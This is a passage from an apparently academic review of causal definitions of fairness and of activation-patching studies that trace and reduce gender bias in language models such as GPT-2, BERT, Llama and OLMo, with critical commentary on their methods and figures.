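Chiappa and Gillam call the effect through department choice "not unfair". Chiappa and Isaac are less sure in the later *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019). They argue that the college may bear no responsibility for where women apply, but that the path is still unfair from society's point of view if discouragement keeps women out of certain departments. The path would also be unfair if the college had cut admission rates in the departments women chose. The admissions data could look the same in each case. Basic counterfactual fairness treats the whole 9-point gap as unfair, whatever its origin.

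The remedy depends on which paths count as unfair. If only the direct path does, the college in the example has nothing to correct. If both do, men and women should have the same overall chance of admission, and the college would have to favour women within departments or move places from one department to another.

This choice can also make familiar statistical tests irrelevant. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used a tool called COMPAS to assess the risk that defendants would reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Its developer replied that the scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Chiappa and Isaac think neither test is appropriate. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, so race can affect who has a record of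 reoffending. A perfect prediction of those records would pass both tests and still contain the effect of unequal policing.

### When a language model needs gender

A model needs gender to choose the right pronoun after "My sister is a nurse", so the pathway from "sister" through gender to "she" is legitimate. A pathway from a job applicant's first name through gender to the model's rating of the applicant is unfair. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) mentions prostate cancer screening as a case where people consider the use of a protected attribute acceptable.

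A single attention head could lie on both the legitimate and the illegitimate pathway, so switching it off might reduce bias in hiring but also make pronoun errors more common. A more precise intervention would remove only the stereotype and keep the model's recognition of gender. Researchers have attempted this in at least one experiment.

Gender can affect a résumé's rating through pathways in society as well as pathways in the model. Comparing the ratings of two résumés that differ only in the name holds the applicant's qualifications fixed, so it measures something close to the direct effect of gender on the rating. It leaves out any effect gender had on the applicant's career. Within the model, the same difference in ratings is the total effect of changing the name, which a researcher can trace through the model's components. A model could treat the two names identically and still mark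 down women for gaps in employment that discrimination caused. Whether that is a fault in the model depends on the same judgement as in the Berkeley case.

### The objection that race and sex are not separate causes

All these definitions assume that it makes sense to change a person's race or sex while holding other things fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this. They dispute *modularity*, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram is a separate mechanism that an intervention can change without altering the rest. In the Berkeley diagram, modularity means that one could break the link between sex and department choice without changing the meaning of sex or its direct effect on admission.

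Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the link between sex and mathematics is what philosophers call *constitutive*, as opposed to causal, because the expectation that men rather than women will study mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. They compare this with religion. Believing in papal infallibility and attending Sunday Mass are part of what Catholicism is, even though a diagram could show them as effects of being Catholic. If every Catholic dropped such beliefs and practices, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, and there would be no reason to expect it to have the same effects.

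In another of their examples, an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational, but we would not normally call it discrimination in the same sense as rejecting women, because earlobes do not affect a person's standing elsewhere in society. If people with attached earlobes also faced pressure to avoid mathematics, the rejection would become a different kind of wrong. On this view, removing the indirect effects of sex to isolate its direct effect also removes much of what makes the direct effect discriminatory.

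Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not deny that a researcher can tell a decision-maker about a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and observe the response, but they deny that the result isolates an effect of Catholicism in general. Their argument does not depend on the practical difficulty of changing anyone's race, a more common objection that Kohler-Hausmann (2019) had already distinguished from it in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*.

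Kasirzadeh and Smart add that counterfactual claims depend on which worlds we count as similar to ours. To assess the claim that Nora would have received a loan if she had not been Latina, we have to imagine a world as similar as possible to ours in which she is not. The claim can be true or false depending on whether this other Nora lives in the same neighbourhood, speaks the same languages and has the same income. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask researchers to state the choices and value judgements behind their counterfactuals, but don't reject counterfactuals altogether.

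This seems to be a strong objection to any single figure for "the effect of race", and a weaker one to narrower claims about how a particular decision-maker used particular information.

### Changing what the decision-maker sees

The main reply relies on that narrower kind of claim. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under names that people perceive as typically black or typically white, and compared how often the employers called back. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) argues that this is a sound causal test even if race is a social construct, because the experimenters changed a signal of race, not race itself. They set the name to what it would plausibly have been if the applicant had belonged to the other group.

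This is how mediation analysis measures an indirect effect, with the name as the mediator. Activation patching applies the same logic inside the model, with a component as the mediator.

Weinberger concedes in reply that the experiment cannot establish what would have happened to someone who had lived as a member of another group, because the applicant's race stays the same throughout. It also cannot detect discrimination that works through qualifications or through indirect proxies such as an address. The experiment also depends on people perceiving the signal as intended. Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped the names Maurice and Jerome because people in a survey did not perceive them as African-American, even though birth records showed that they were disproportionately African-American names.

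Causal analysis alone cannot establish what counts as a signal of a protected attribute. Weinberger discusses a man whose employer fires him for being married to a man. He would have kept his job if he had been a woman married to a man, which suggests sex discrimination. But he would still have lost it if he had been a woman married to a woman, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation. Choosing between these comparisons requires a view about what sex discrimination is. Anyone who writes minimal pairs for a language model faces the same choice. When changing "he" to "she" in "He lives with his husband", the writer must either keep "husband", which changes the person's apparent orientation, or also change "husband" to "wife" to keep the orientation the same.

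Hu and Kohler-Hausmann returned to the dispute in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024). They accept that discrimination can be tested for, but argue that the tests need a theory of what race is and what fair treatment would be. Others oppose giving up the idea that race is a cause. Marcellesi argued in *Is Race a Cause?* that we cannot explain racial discrimination without it.

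The disagreement has continued into 2026. *Racial difference and difference-making* (Hu, 2026) describes a tension between two widely held ideas, that race is defined partly by the many inequalities that go with it and that a cause makes a difference when other things are equal. *Race as a Cause* (Woodward, 2026) takes a middle position. It agrees that claims about race as a cause often involve unclear counterfactuals and violate modularity, but proposes keeping causal analysis and applying it to the specific mechanisms that produce racial disadvantage.

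For language models, this advice would mean reporting the effect of a first name on a rating, or of a pronoun on a predicted occupation, instead of a single "effect of gender". Reporting these effects separately also avoids assuming that different cues act through the same components, since an attention head that carries the influence of "she" may not carry the influence of "Emily".

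## Experiments that trace bias to components

Vig and colleagues described their 2020 study of GPT-2 as a first attempt to use mediation analysis to interpret language models. Other researchers call the procedure activation patching or causal tracing, and some still use the study's sentences and measure of bias. GPT-2 is now small and old, so the exact heads and neurons found in it matter less than how the search worked and how far its results can be trusted. Three papers published between June and November 2026 apply related methods to newer models.

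### The nurse example in numbers

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is roughly 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio is about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

This figure includes effects through every path in the model. To measure one neuron's indirect effect, an experimenter runs "The nurse said that" but replaces the neuron's activation at "nurse" with the one saved at "man" from a run of "The man said that".

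To measure the direct effect, the prompt is changed to "The man said that" while the neuron keeps the value it had for "nurse". In the table below, the first two ratios come from GPT-2 and the last two are invented.

| Prompt | Neuron's value comes from | Ratio of "he" to "she" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | nurse | 0.14 | (baseline) |
| The man said that | man | 13.1 | Total: 92.6 |
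| The man said that | nurse | 9.1 | Direct: 9.1 / 0.14 − 1 = 64 |
| The nurse said that | man | 0.21 | Indirect: 0.21 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.5 |

Patching one word's activation into another word's place works best when corresponding words in the two prompts have the same token positions. Vig and colleagues used only professions that are a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, so "man" always takes the position of the word it replaces.

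### Models, sentences and a control

Vig and colleagues ran the neuron experiments on the 2,873 profession prompts. They replaced jobs stereotyped as female with "man" and jobs stereotyped as male with "woman", so every change went against the stereotype. For attention heads, they used Winobias and Winogender, two existing sets of sentences for testing gender bias in pronoun resolution. The sentence about the nurse who examined the farmer comes from Winobias. In these experiments, they swapped the pronoun and patched the attention from it to the rest of the sentence. If a head attends more to "nurse" after "she" and more to "farmer" after "he", it may be steering the model towards the stereotypical continuation.

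The experiments measured total effects in five sizes of GPT-2, including a distilled version (a small model trained to imitate a larger one). As a control, they tested a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights.

| Model | Parameters | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 million | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distilled | 82 million | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
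| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

The random model shows almost no effect on the profession prompts, so the large effects on those prompts must come from training. The contrast is weaker on the other two sets, partly because of how Vig and colleagues selected the sentences. Unless they stated otherwise, they kept only sentences with a positive total effect and then dropped the lowest quarter of those. This filter gives even an unbiased model an average effect above zero.

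The filter mattered most for the smallest model, the distilled one. Winobias had 160 usable sentences in its development set and 130 in its test set, while Winogender had 44. In GPT-2 small, the filter kept 87 of the 160 development sentences and raised the average effect from 0.115 to 0.249. In the distilled model, it kept 61, which implies that only about half of the 160 had a positive effect, and raised the average from 0.012 to 0.118. Without the filter, there is little sign that the distilled model has this bias.

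### Searching for the components that matter

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form far too many possible sets to test them all, so Vig and colleagues used two shortcuts.

A *top-k* search patches each head alone, ranks the heads by their indirect effects and selects the k highest. It needs only one patched run per head for each sentence. However, two heads with the same function will both rank high, even if patching the second adds no further effect once the first is patched.

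A *greedy* search begins with the head that has the largest effect. It then tries adding each remaining head, keeps the one that raises the joint effect most, and repeats. This accounts for overlap between heads but takes much more computation. Choosing 10 heads out of 144 takes about 1,400 patched runs per sentence, compared with 144 for top-k. A greedy search can also miss the best set, because it never drops a head it has chosen. A theorem guarantees at least 63% of the best possible result, but only if adding a component never lowers the effect and each addition helps less than the one before. Vig and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not meet these conditions.

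On Winobias, patching 10 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of patching all 144. The first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5, in the middle of the model. Across the four smaller versions of GPT-2, matching the full effect took 6% to 8% of the heads on Winobias and 4% to 5% on Winogender. The random model showed no such concentration.

Many of the 144 heads lowered the effect when patched, so the result for patching all of them is what remains after opposing effects partly cancel out. Ten heads that all change the effect in the same direction can therefore match that result even if the other 134 also have effects.

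Vig and colleagues also looked at what the three most influential heads attend to. In their example, head 10 in layer 5 attends from the pronoun to the person who fits the stereotype, head 8 in the same layer attends to the words after that person, and head 6 in layer 4 attends to the other person. Earlier work had linked head 10 to working out whom a pronoun refers to, so it may lie on both a legitimate and an unfair pathway.

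A neuron here is one number in the vector that a layer produces for the profession word, and layer 0 is the starting word vector. A greedy search over neurons would have taken too long, so neurons were selected by top-k and added in blocks of 96. Patching about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of those selected were in layers 0 and 1. Much of the difference between "nurse" and "man" is therefore already present when the model reads the word, whereas the attention heads that connect a pronoun to a job are in deeper layers.

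The gender-neutral prompts, with "person" and "they", produced much smaller total effects (7.5 in GPT-2 small), and the most influential neurons in GPT-2 medium were spread more evenly across the layers. Vig and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference.

### Do the effects of single components add up?

The conference version of the study, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues), covers only how concentrated the effects are. The longer version also covers how they combine.

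The sum of the attention heads' individual indirect effects differed by only 0.7% to 11.3% from the joint effect of patching all heads at once. Vig and colleagues inferred that the heads work mostly independently. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect. The indirect effect, which passes through the attention weights, was larger than the direct effect in every model except the distilled one.

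Neurons behaved very differently:

| | Distilled | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of individual effects | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Joint effect of all neurons | 130.9 | 112.3 | 116.0 | 96.9 | 225.2 |

Patching every neuron at the profession word gives the rest of the model exactly what it would have received from "man", so the joint effect in the lower row equals the total effect by construction. The individual effects are surprisingly small in comparison. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons combine synergistically, meaning they amplify each other.

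The scale of measurement could explain much of this gap, because effects on a ratio multiply. If thousands of neurons each raised the ratio by a tiny percentage, and these percentages summed to 4.0, the joint effect would be about e⁴ − 1, or 54, without any amplification. That is already about half of the 112.3 in GPT-2 small. For the distilled model, the same calculation gives almost 900, far above the actual 130.9, which would suggest that its neurons partly duplicate each other. (These are rough figures, because averaging over different prompts also affects the result.)

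Heads would also look more independent than neurons even if both kinds of component interacted equally, because heads were tested on sentences with small total effects and neurons on sentences with very large ones. When effects multiply, two effects of 10% combine to 21%, which is nearly their sum, while two effects of 900% combine to 9,900%, far above their sum of 1,800%.

### What changes when "nurse" becomes "man"

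Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes the job as well as changing the gender, so a neuron that responds to medical words will also change its activation. The procedure can't distinguish this change from a response to gender.

The total effect also would not be zero in an unbiased model. Suppose a model gave "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse" but responded to "man" as GPT-2 does. Its ratio would rise from 1 to 13.1, a total effect of 12.1, although preferring "he" after "man" is correct. On a logarithmic scale, this correct response accounts for more than half of the change in the nurse example, and the stereotype for the rest. A neuron that only detects that "man" is masculine could therefore rank high in a search for bias. The random control can't rule this out, because an untrained model has learned neither the stereotype nor the meaning of "man".

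The logarithm of the total effect correlated with people's ratings of how strongly gendered each profession is, at 0.35 to 0.45 depending on the model. This is some evidence that the stereotype contributes, but it concerns the model's output and doesn't establish which neurons carry the stereotype.

The pronoun swap avoids both problems. Changing "she" to "he" in the Winobias sentence leaves the nurse and the farmer unchanged. A model that ignored gender when deciding who the pronoun refers to would give the same ratio before and after the swap, so its total effect would be zero. However, Vig and colleagues used the swap only for attention heads and the profession prompts only for neurons. The results for heads are therefore easier to interpret as findings about stereotypes than the results for neurons.

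### A measure that a few prompts can dominate

A ratio of probabilities can grow without limit as its denominator approaches zero. Even with "man" in every prompt, the ratio of "he" to "she" ranged from 3.0 to 55.4 across the 17 templates. Vig and colleagues used proportional changes to compensate for this variation, but proportional changes also vary widely.

For GPT-2 small, they report an average total effect of 129.36 for professions stereotyped as female and 15.16 for those stereotyped as male, and suggest that people hold narrower stereotypes about women's jobs. But the overall average is 112.28, which would require about 85% of the prompts to be in the female group, and the list of professions has far more male-stereotyped jobs than female ones. The two labels may be swapped. Either way, one group's average is more than eight times the other's, so the overall average is a poor measure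 of the effect in the lower group.

Vig and colleagues repeated the analysis with measures that limit the influence of extreme prompts. One approach rescales the probabilities of "he" and "she" to add up to 1. In the nurse example, the rescaled probability of "he" rises from 12% to 93%. The *total variation distance*, which measures how much probability has moved between the two words and cannot exceed 1, is 0.81 for this change, compared with 92.6 on the original measure.

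Under the alternative measures, the effect appeared in broadly the same layers and heads, although it was less concentrated in absolute terms. This is good evidence that extreme prompts did not create the pattern. The evidence that larger models are more biased is weaker. On Winobias, the total effect rises from 0.249 in GPT-2 small to 1.049 in GPT-2 XL on the original measure, but only from 0.405 to 0.456 in total variation distance. On Winogender, total variation distance rises from 0.318 in GPT-2 small to 0.364 in GPT-2 XL, but the distilled model, the smallest of all, has a higher value (0.341) than GPT-2 large (0.322).

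Results from other models of the time were mixed. Two models that predict the next word, as GPT-2 does, also had a few influential heads. BERT and its relatives fill in missing words, so there is no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words. Vig and colleagues tried six scoring methods, and the influential heads in the larger BERT model stood out under only some of them. None of the other models had quite the same pattern of neuron effects across layers as GPT-2.

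### Searching for several components at once

Testing components one by one can miss those that matter only in combination. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust all components together. They give each component a setting from 0 to 1. At 0 the component keeps its own activation, at 1 it takes the activation from the changed text, and in between it gets a mixture of the two.

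Gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks, then turns all the dials at once to raise the measured effect. A penalty that grows during the search pushes most dials to 0 and the rest to 1. The search stops once the set is small enough, then selects the components with dials above 0.5.

Yan and colleagues tested this on the profession prompts, Winobias and Winogender, using the five GPT-2 models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives the effect of patching the selected heads on Winogender. The random search tries 1,000 sets and keeps the best one.

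| Search | GPT-2 medium, 10% of heads | GPT-2 medium, 40% of heads | Minutes | Llama-3.2-1B, 10% of heads | Llama-3.2-1B, 40% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.23 | 0.326 | 0.418 |
| Top-k | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.76 | 0.450 | 0.366 |
| Greedy | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.28 | (too slow) | (too slow) |
| Yan and colleagues | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.56 | 0.366 | 2.449 |

On GPT-2 medium, the new method comes close to the greedy search and is 229 times faster. It is 1.76 times faster than top-k. The Llama results are more worrying for older studies, because the effect of the top-k selection falls as it adds more heads. On Winobias, the top-k selection of 10% of Llama's heads did worse than the best random set, at 0.279 against 0.322. A ranking of single heads that works reasonably well on GPT-2 may therefore be misleading on a newer model.

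Yan and colleagues also patched pairs of heads in three layers of GPT-2 small and compared each pair's joint effect with the sum of its separate effects. The joint effect was larger than the sum for some pairs and smaller for others. Such positive and negative interactions can cancel in a total over all 144 heads, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the near-additivity that Vig and colleagues found. But it makes that total poor evidence that the heads work independently.

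Different searches also select different components. When each search chose 20% of the heads in GPT-2 small on Winobias, the new method's selection had an overlap of 0.64 with the greedy one and 0.44 with the top-k one, where 1 means identical sets. But their effects were similar, at 0.115, 0.116 and 0.111. So the heads responsible for gender bias may not form a single well-defined set, even for one model and one group of sentences.

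The neuron results show how a search that maximises an unbounded measure can go wrong. In GPT-2 medium, replacing the profession with "man" or "woman" has an average effect of about 116, but Yan and colleagues found a set of at most 5% of the neurons with an effect of 68 million. In Qwen3-1.7B, the corresponding effect was above 200 billion.

The total effect is only 116, so these neurons cannot be carrying 68 million units of it. Yan and colleagues report that about half of all heads or neurons raise the measure and the other half lower it. A search that patches only those that raise it leaves out the components that normally lower it, so it puts the model in a state that neither text would produce. The search finds neurons that can strongly affect the pronoun, which could be useful for controlling the model, but it does not show how the bias normally arises.

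### Tracing a style of writing

In the experiments described so far, the prompt names a person's job or gender. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied whether the user's writing style affects the answer. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One version had more features that linguists associate with women, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" in place of "I". The other was more direct, in a style associated with men.

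Four models tended to use shorter words and easier sentences when answering the women-associated versions, mainly for emails and job applications. GPT-4's answers were also less formal. Whether this is a disadvantage depends on the document, since a plain email may be better than an elaborate one. When Van Koevering and Field asked for the text to end with a typically male or female name, the name did not significantly affect the complexity of the answers.

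They then looked inside Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where a probe could distinguish the two writing styles with up to 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with up to 71.7%. As in the tense experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, the model contained information, here the name's gender, that did not visibly affect its output.

To find where style affects the model, Van Koevering and Field patched whole layers. For 1,034 pairs of prompts, they replaced one layer's activations during the women-associated version with those from the men-associated version. They measured the change in next-word probabilities with the *KL divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The average was highest at layer 0 (6.574) and stayed around 6.4 or above up to layer 7. Van Koevering and Field concluded that style has its effect through representations that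 can be localised in the early layers.

The figures only weakly support this. The divergence was still 5.887 at layer 15 and 5.444 at layer 22, so it fell by only 17% between the first layer and one near the end of this 28-layer model. It varied much more between prompts, with standard deviations above 3.3.

Another limitation is that the measure rises whenever the output changes, even if the output doesn't become more like the answer to the men-associated prompt. The two versions also differ in much more than style. One request became "Write a cover letter" in the direct version, while the other version began "Could you possibly help us out by drafting" one. Replacing a whole layer therefore also replaces information about length, word order and phrasing. Patching between two rewrites in the same style would help estimate how much of the divergence is unrelated to gender-associated features.

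A weakness of the study is that people found the women-associated rewrites less realistic. On a five-point scale, these averaged 3.35, compared with 4.33 for the men-associated rewrites and 4.37 for real prompts. Unnatural wording could therefore explain some of the difference in the answers. The behavioural finding still merits follow-up because it concerns a proxy that would remain after names were removed, but the location of its mechanism remains uncertain.

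### Before and after post-training

Most models in use today have gone through *post-training*, where developers train a model that already predicts text to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. If this moved bias to other components, results from the original model would no longer apply. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B before and after post-training. It also traced bias in Pythia 1B, which has no post-trained version.

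Yahia and colleagues took their sentences from StereoSet, a collection of sentence pairs about gender, race and professions. In one pair, the first sentence says Italy is known for being full of "lazy" people, and the second says "diligent" instead. They measured how much more probability the model assigns to the stereotypical version, using the average difference in log probability per token. This avoids the earlier measure's ratios, which could become extremely large.

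Their patching also runs in the opposite direction from Vig and colleagues' procedure. Instead of bringing in activations from a different word, they damage the word that names the group and then repair one part of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally.
2. In the corrupted run, random noise disrupts the internal representation of the group word, here "Italy".
3. In the patched run, the noise stays but one activation gets its clean value back.

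They define the indirect effect as the proportion of the lost preference that the repair restores:

indirect effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In OLMo 2 before post-training, the noise lowers the gender preference by 0.096, from 0.241 to 0.145. Restoring the group word's activation after the first layer recovers 70% of that loss, raising the preference to about 0.212.

The noise removes only 40% of the preference in this case. The other 60% remains even though the group word is badly damaged, perhaps because some stereotypical words are more probable in that sentence whoever it is about. The indirect effects measure only the part that the noise removes, so a component with an effect of 0.7 accounts for about 28% of the measured preference for the stereotype.

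Before post-training, restoring the group word's activations in the first few layers had these effects on gender bias:

| Model | Whole activation after the first layer | Feedforward outputs only | Attention outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

The early layers matter in every model, but the components that matter within them differ. In Llama and Pythia, the feedforward blocks can restore most of the lost preference, while attention can restore hardly any. In Qwen, either can restore about three quarters of it, and in OLMo neither restores much alone. An engineer who finds the relevant components in one model therefore can't assume the same ones matter in another.

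Post-training changed much less. The curves of indirect effects across the layers differed by at most 0.17 between the versions of a model before and after post-training. Yahia and colleagues also repaired the post-trained model with activations from the earlier version, and vice versa. For the group word at the first layer, the result differed by at most 0.024 from a repair with the model's own activations.

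The strength of the preference for stereotypes about professions changed slightly. It rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and by 9.7% in Qwen2.5. It fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2, although that fall was within the margin of error.

In these models, then, components found before post-training are probably still the relevant ones afterwards. This is less surprising given how little post-training changed the weights. The similarity between the weights before and after was 0.995 in OLMo 2, 0.987 in Llama 3.2 and above 0.999 in Qwen2.5, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction. All the traced models are also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Heavier post-training or a larger model could give a different result.

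Yahia and colleagues also tracked bias across more than 780 training checkpoints, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In OLMo 2 1B, bias scores rose most sharply in the first 6.82% of pre-training, at about the same time as the model's general language ability improved fastest, and then stayed fairly stable. The model also tended to favor the stereotypical version of a sentence more strongly when that wording was more common in the training text.

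The ordinary post-training of these models left the pathways largely intact. Yahia and colleagues conclude from these results that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training, but the evidence doesn't establish this because the study did not test post-training aimed specifically at the components that carry the bias.

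## Experiments that retrain, mask or prune the components found

After ranking components by indirect effect, an engineer still has to change the model to remove the bias. Activation patching is unsuitable for this because it copies an activation from a matching text, and in ordinary use a model receives only one text. The change has to work on every input, so the engineer either trains the chosen components further or switches them off.

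Retraining or removing the components found is not certain to help. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies gender bias in models that take both images and text, cautions that mediation results locate the largest shifts in output under one experimental design and do not determine what to modify. A useful experiment therefore compares the chosen components with others of the same kind, ideally picked at random. If retraining or removing the random components works just as well, the mediation analysis did not improve the choice of components.

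### Retraining ten attention heads

Chintam and colleagues used three methods, all with the profession prompts, to look for the attention heads behind gender bias in GPT-2 small. For mediation analysis, they patched one head at a time and kept the ten with the largest indirect effects. *Automated circuit discovery* tests the connections between components and discards those with little effect on the gap between the two pronouns' probabilities. *DiffMask+*, their own method, gives each head a setting between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the settings together, much as Yan and colleagues later did. It also penalises changes in the rest of the model's predictions, which favours heads that affect the pronoun and little else.

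Five heads were in the top ten of all three methods. Chintam and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the model (trained it further on a smaller, specialised body of text), changing only the weights of the chosen heads. The text came from a collection of 25,844 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, and the task was still to predict the next word.

They measured bias on the profession prompts, on Winobias and on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. Each score is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so a model with no systematic preference would score about 50%. They also measured *perplexity* on ordinary text, here Wikipedia articles. The worse a model predicts the text, the higher its perplexity. A perplexity of 24 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing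 among 24 equally likely tokens.

The table gives average changes over five training runs. Positive bias figures mean less bias, and a dagger marks those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Part retrained | CrowS-Pairs | Winobias | Professions | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 3.5%† | 1.4% | 1.9%† | 16.6% |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 4.8%† | 0.9% | 2.9%† | 17.5% |
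| Ten random heads | −0.2% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 17.0% |
| Attention in the last four layers | −0.2% | 4.2%† | 3.2%† | 12.6% |
| Whole model | −1.4% | 4.6%† | 2.3% | 44.2% |

Chintam and colleagues conclude that retraining a few well-chosen heads reduces bias with less damage than retraining the whole model. Perplexity rose from 23.69 to 27.62 when they retrained the ten heads selected by mediation analysis, and to 34.16 when they retrained everything. The choice of heads doesn't explain this difference, because retraining ten random heads did about as much damage. The number of heads alone doesn't explain it either, because retraining attention in the last four layers, which have 48 heads, did less damage than retraining any of the sets of ten.

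The choice of heads seems to explain the gain on CrowS-Pairs, where retraining random heads brought no improvement. Retraining all the attention in the last four layers, where most of the heads found are, brought no improvement either, so a late position in the model is not enough to produce the gain. On Winobias, however, the chosen heads did no better than the random ones.

All the gains are small. Retraining the heads selected by mediation analysis lowered the share of CrowS-Pairs in which the model preferred the stereotypical sentence from 58% to 56%. On the profession prompts, the rate at which it preferred the stereotypical pronoun fell only from 84% to 82%, even though the search for heads had used these prompts.

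The heads from automated circuit discovery may not independently confirm the result, because their reported results match those of the mediation-selected heads to the last decimal on all seven measures. The overlaps between the three top-ten lists imply that the two sets differ by at least one head, so identical results over five runs would be surprising, and one row may be a copying error. Retraining the full circuit, which also includes feedforward blocks and word vectors, raised perplexity by 38.8% and did not improve the CrowS-Pairs score.

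A head that carries a stereotype might also help the model use gender correctly. Chintam and colleagues checked this with BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. After they retrained the heads selected by mediation analysis, overall accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. Accuracy on gender agreement (preferring "Maria hurt herself" to "Maria hurt himself") stayed at about 95%, so the model could still use gender correctly, at least in simple sentences.

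### Training a sentiment model to ignore gender

Training on balanced text reduces bias only indirectly, because it still rewards only good predictions. Da, Bossa and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Bias in Sentiment Analysis Models Through Causal Mediation Analysis*, added an explicit penalty for treating men and women differently. They used two BERT models that classify text as positive or negative, one trained on film reviews and the other on 60,000 Amazon product reviews.

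The experiment used minimal pairs made by swapping gendered words, as in "The situation makes the boy feel sad" and "The situation makes the girl feel sad". Both sentences have the same sentiment, so an unbiased model would have a total effect of zero. When "man" replaced "nurse", even an unbiased model would have had a nonzero total effect.

BERT adds a marker to the start of every text, and the classifier reads the vector at that position after the last layer. Da and colleagues patched the 768 neurons at this position in each of the 12 layers, one neuron at a time:

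indirect effect of a neuron = | original output − output with the neuron at its value for the swapped sentence |

They averaged these effects over the sentences and added them up within each layer. The totals were highest near the end of each model, so they selected the last four layers of the film review model and the last three of the Amazon model. These layers contain a quarter to a third of the neurons they tested, a much larger share than ten heads out of 144.

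They then fine-tuned only the selected layers and the classifier, using this loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

L(z) = L_classification(z) + λ × L_fairness(z, z̃)

L_fairness(z, z̃) = 1 − cosine similarity of g(z) and g(z̃)

Here z is the original sentence, z̃ is the version with the gender swapped, and g gives the classifier's vector for a sentence. The classification term grows when the model gets the sentiment wrong. The fairness term is zero when the vectors for the two sentences point in the same direction, and grows as they diverge. λ weights the fairness term, and Da and colleagues set it to 10,000 for film reviews and 1,000 for Amazon reviews. The film review model needed only 399 sentence pairs for this stage.

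The evaluation used 8,400 template sentences, such as "Monica feels angry" and "Albert feels angry". In both models, the fine-tuning brought the scores for male and female sentences closer together and improved sentiment accuracy. An earlier method by Huang and colleagues uses the same kind of fairness penalty but trains every layer. It also reduced bias, but its accuracy fell as fairness improved.

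The gain in accuracy was measured on the same template sentences as the fairness results. A sentence like "Monica feels angry" is much easier to classify than most reviews, so the gain doesn't establish that the repaired models judge real reviews as well as before.

The fairness measure can also miss differences between paired sentences. It is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one set of scores would have to shift to match another, so opposite differences can cancel out. If two sentences about women score 0.3 and 0.5, and the matching sentences about men score 0.5 and 0.3, the distance is zero although each pair differs by 0.2. Da and colleagues also plotted the differences within pairs, and these shrank after the fine-tuning, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation.

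It is less clear whether the mediation analysis was needed. Da and colleagues compared the selected layers with the whole model, but not with an equal number of other layers. Retraining only the end of a network is already a common remedy for unintended correlations, and they cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which retraining the last layer alone was enough. An engineer might well have picked the same layers without measuring indirect effects.

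### Masking a shortcut, or unlearning it

*Identifying and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Natural Language Understanding* (Sae Lim, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, 2024) compares its chosen neurons with random ones. Its main target is the word-overlap shortcut in natural language inference, and it does not study social bias.

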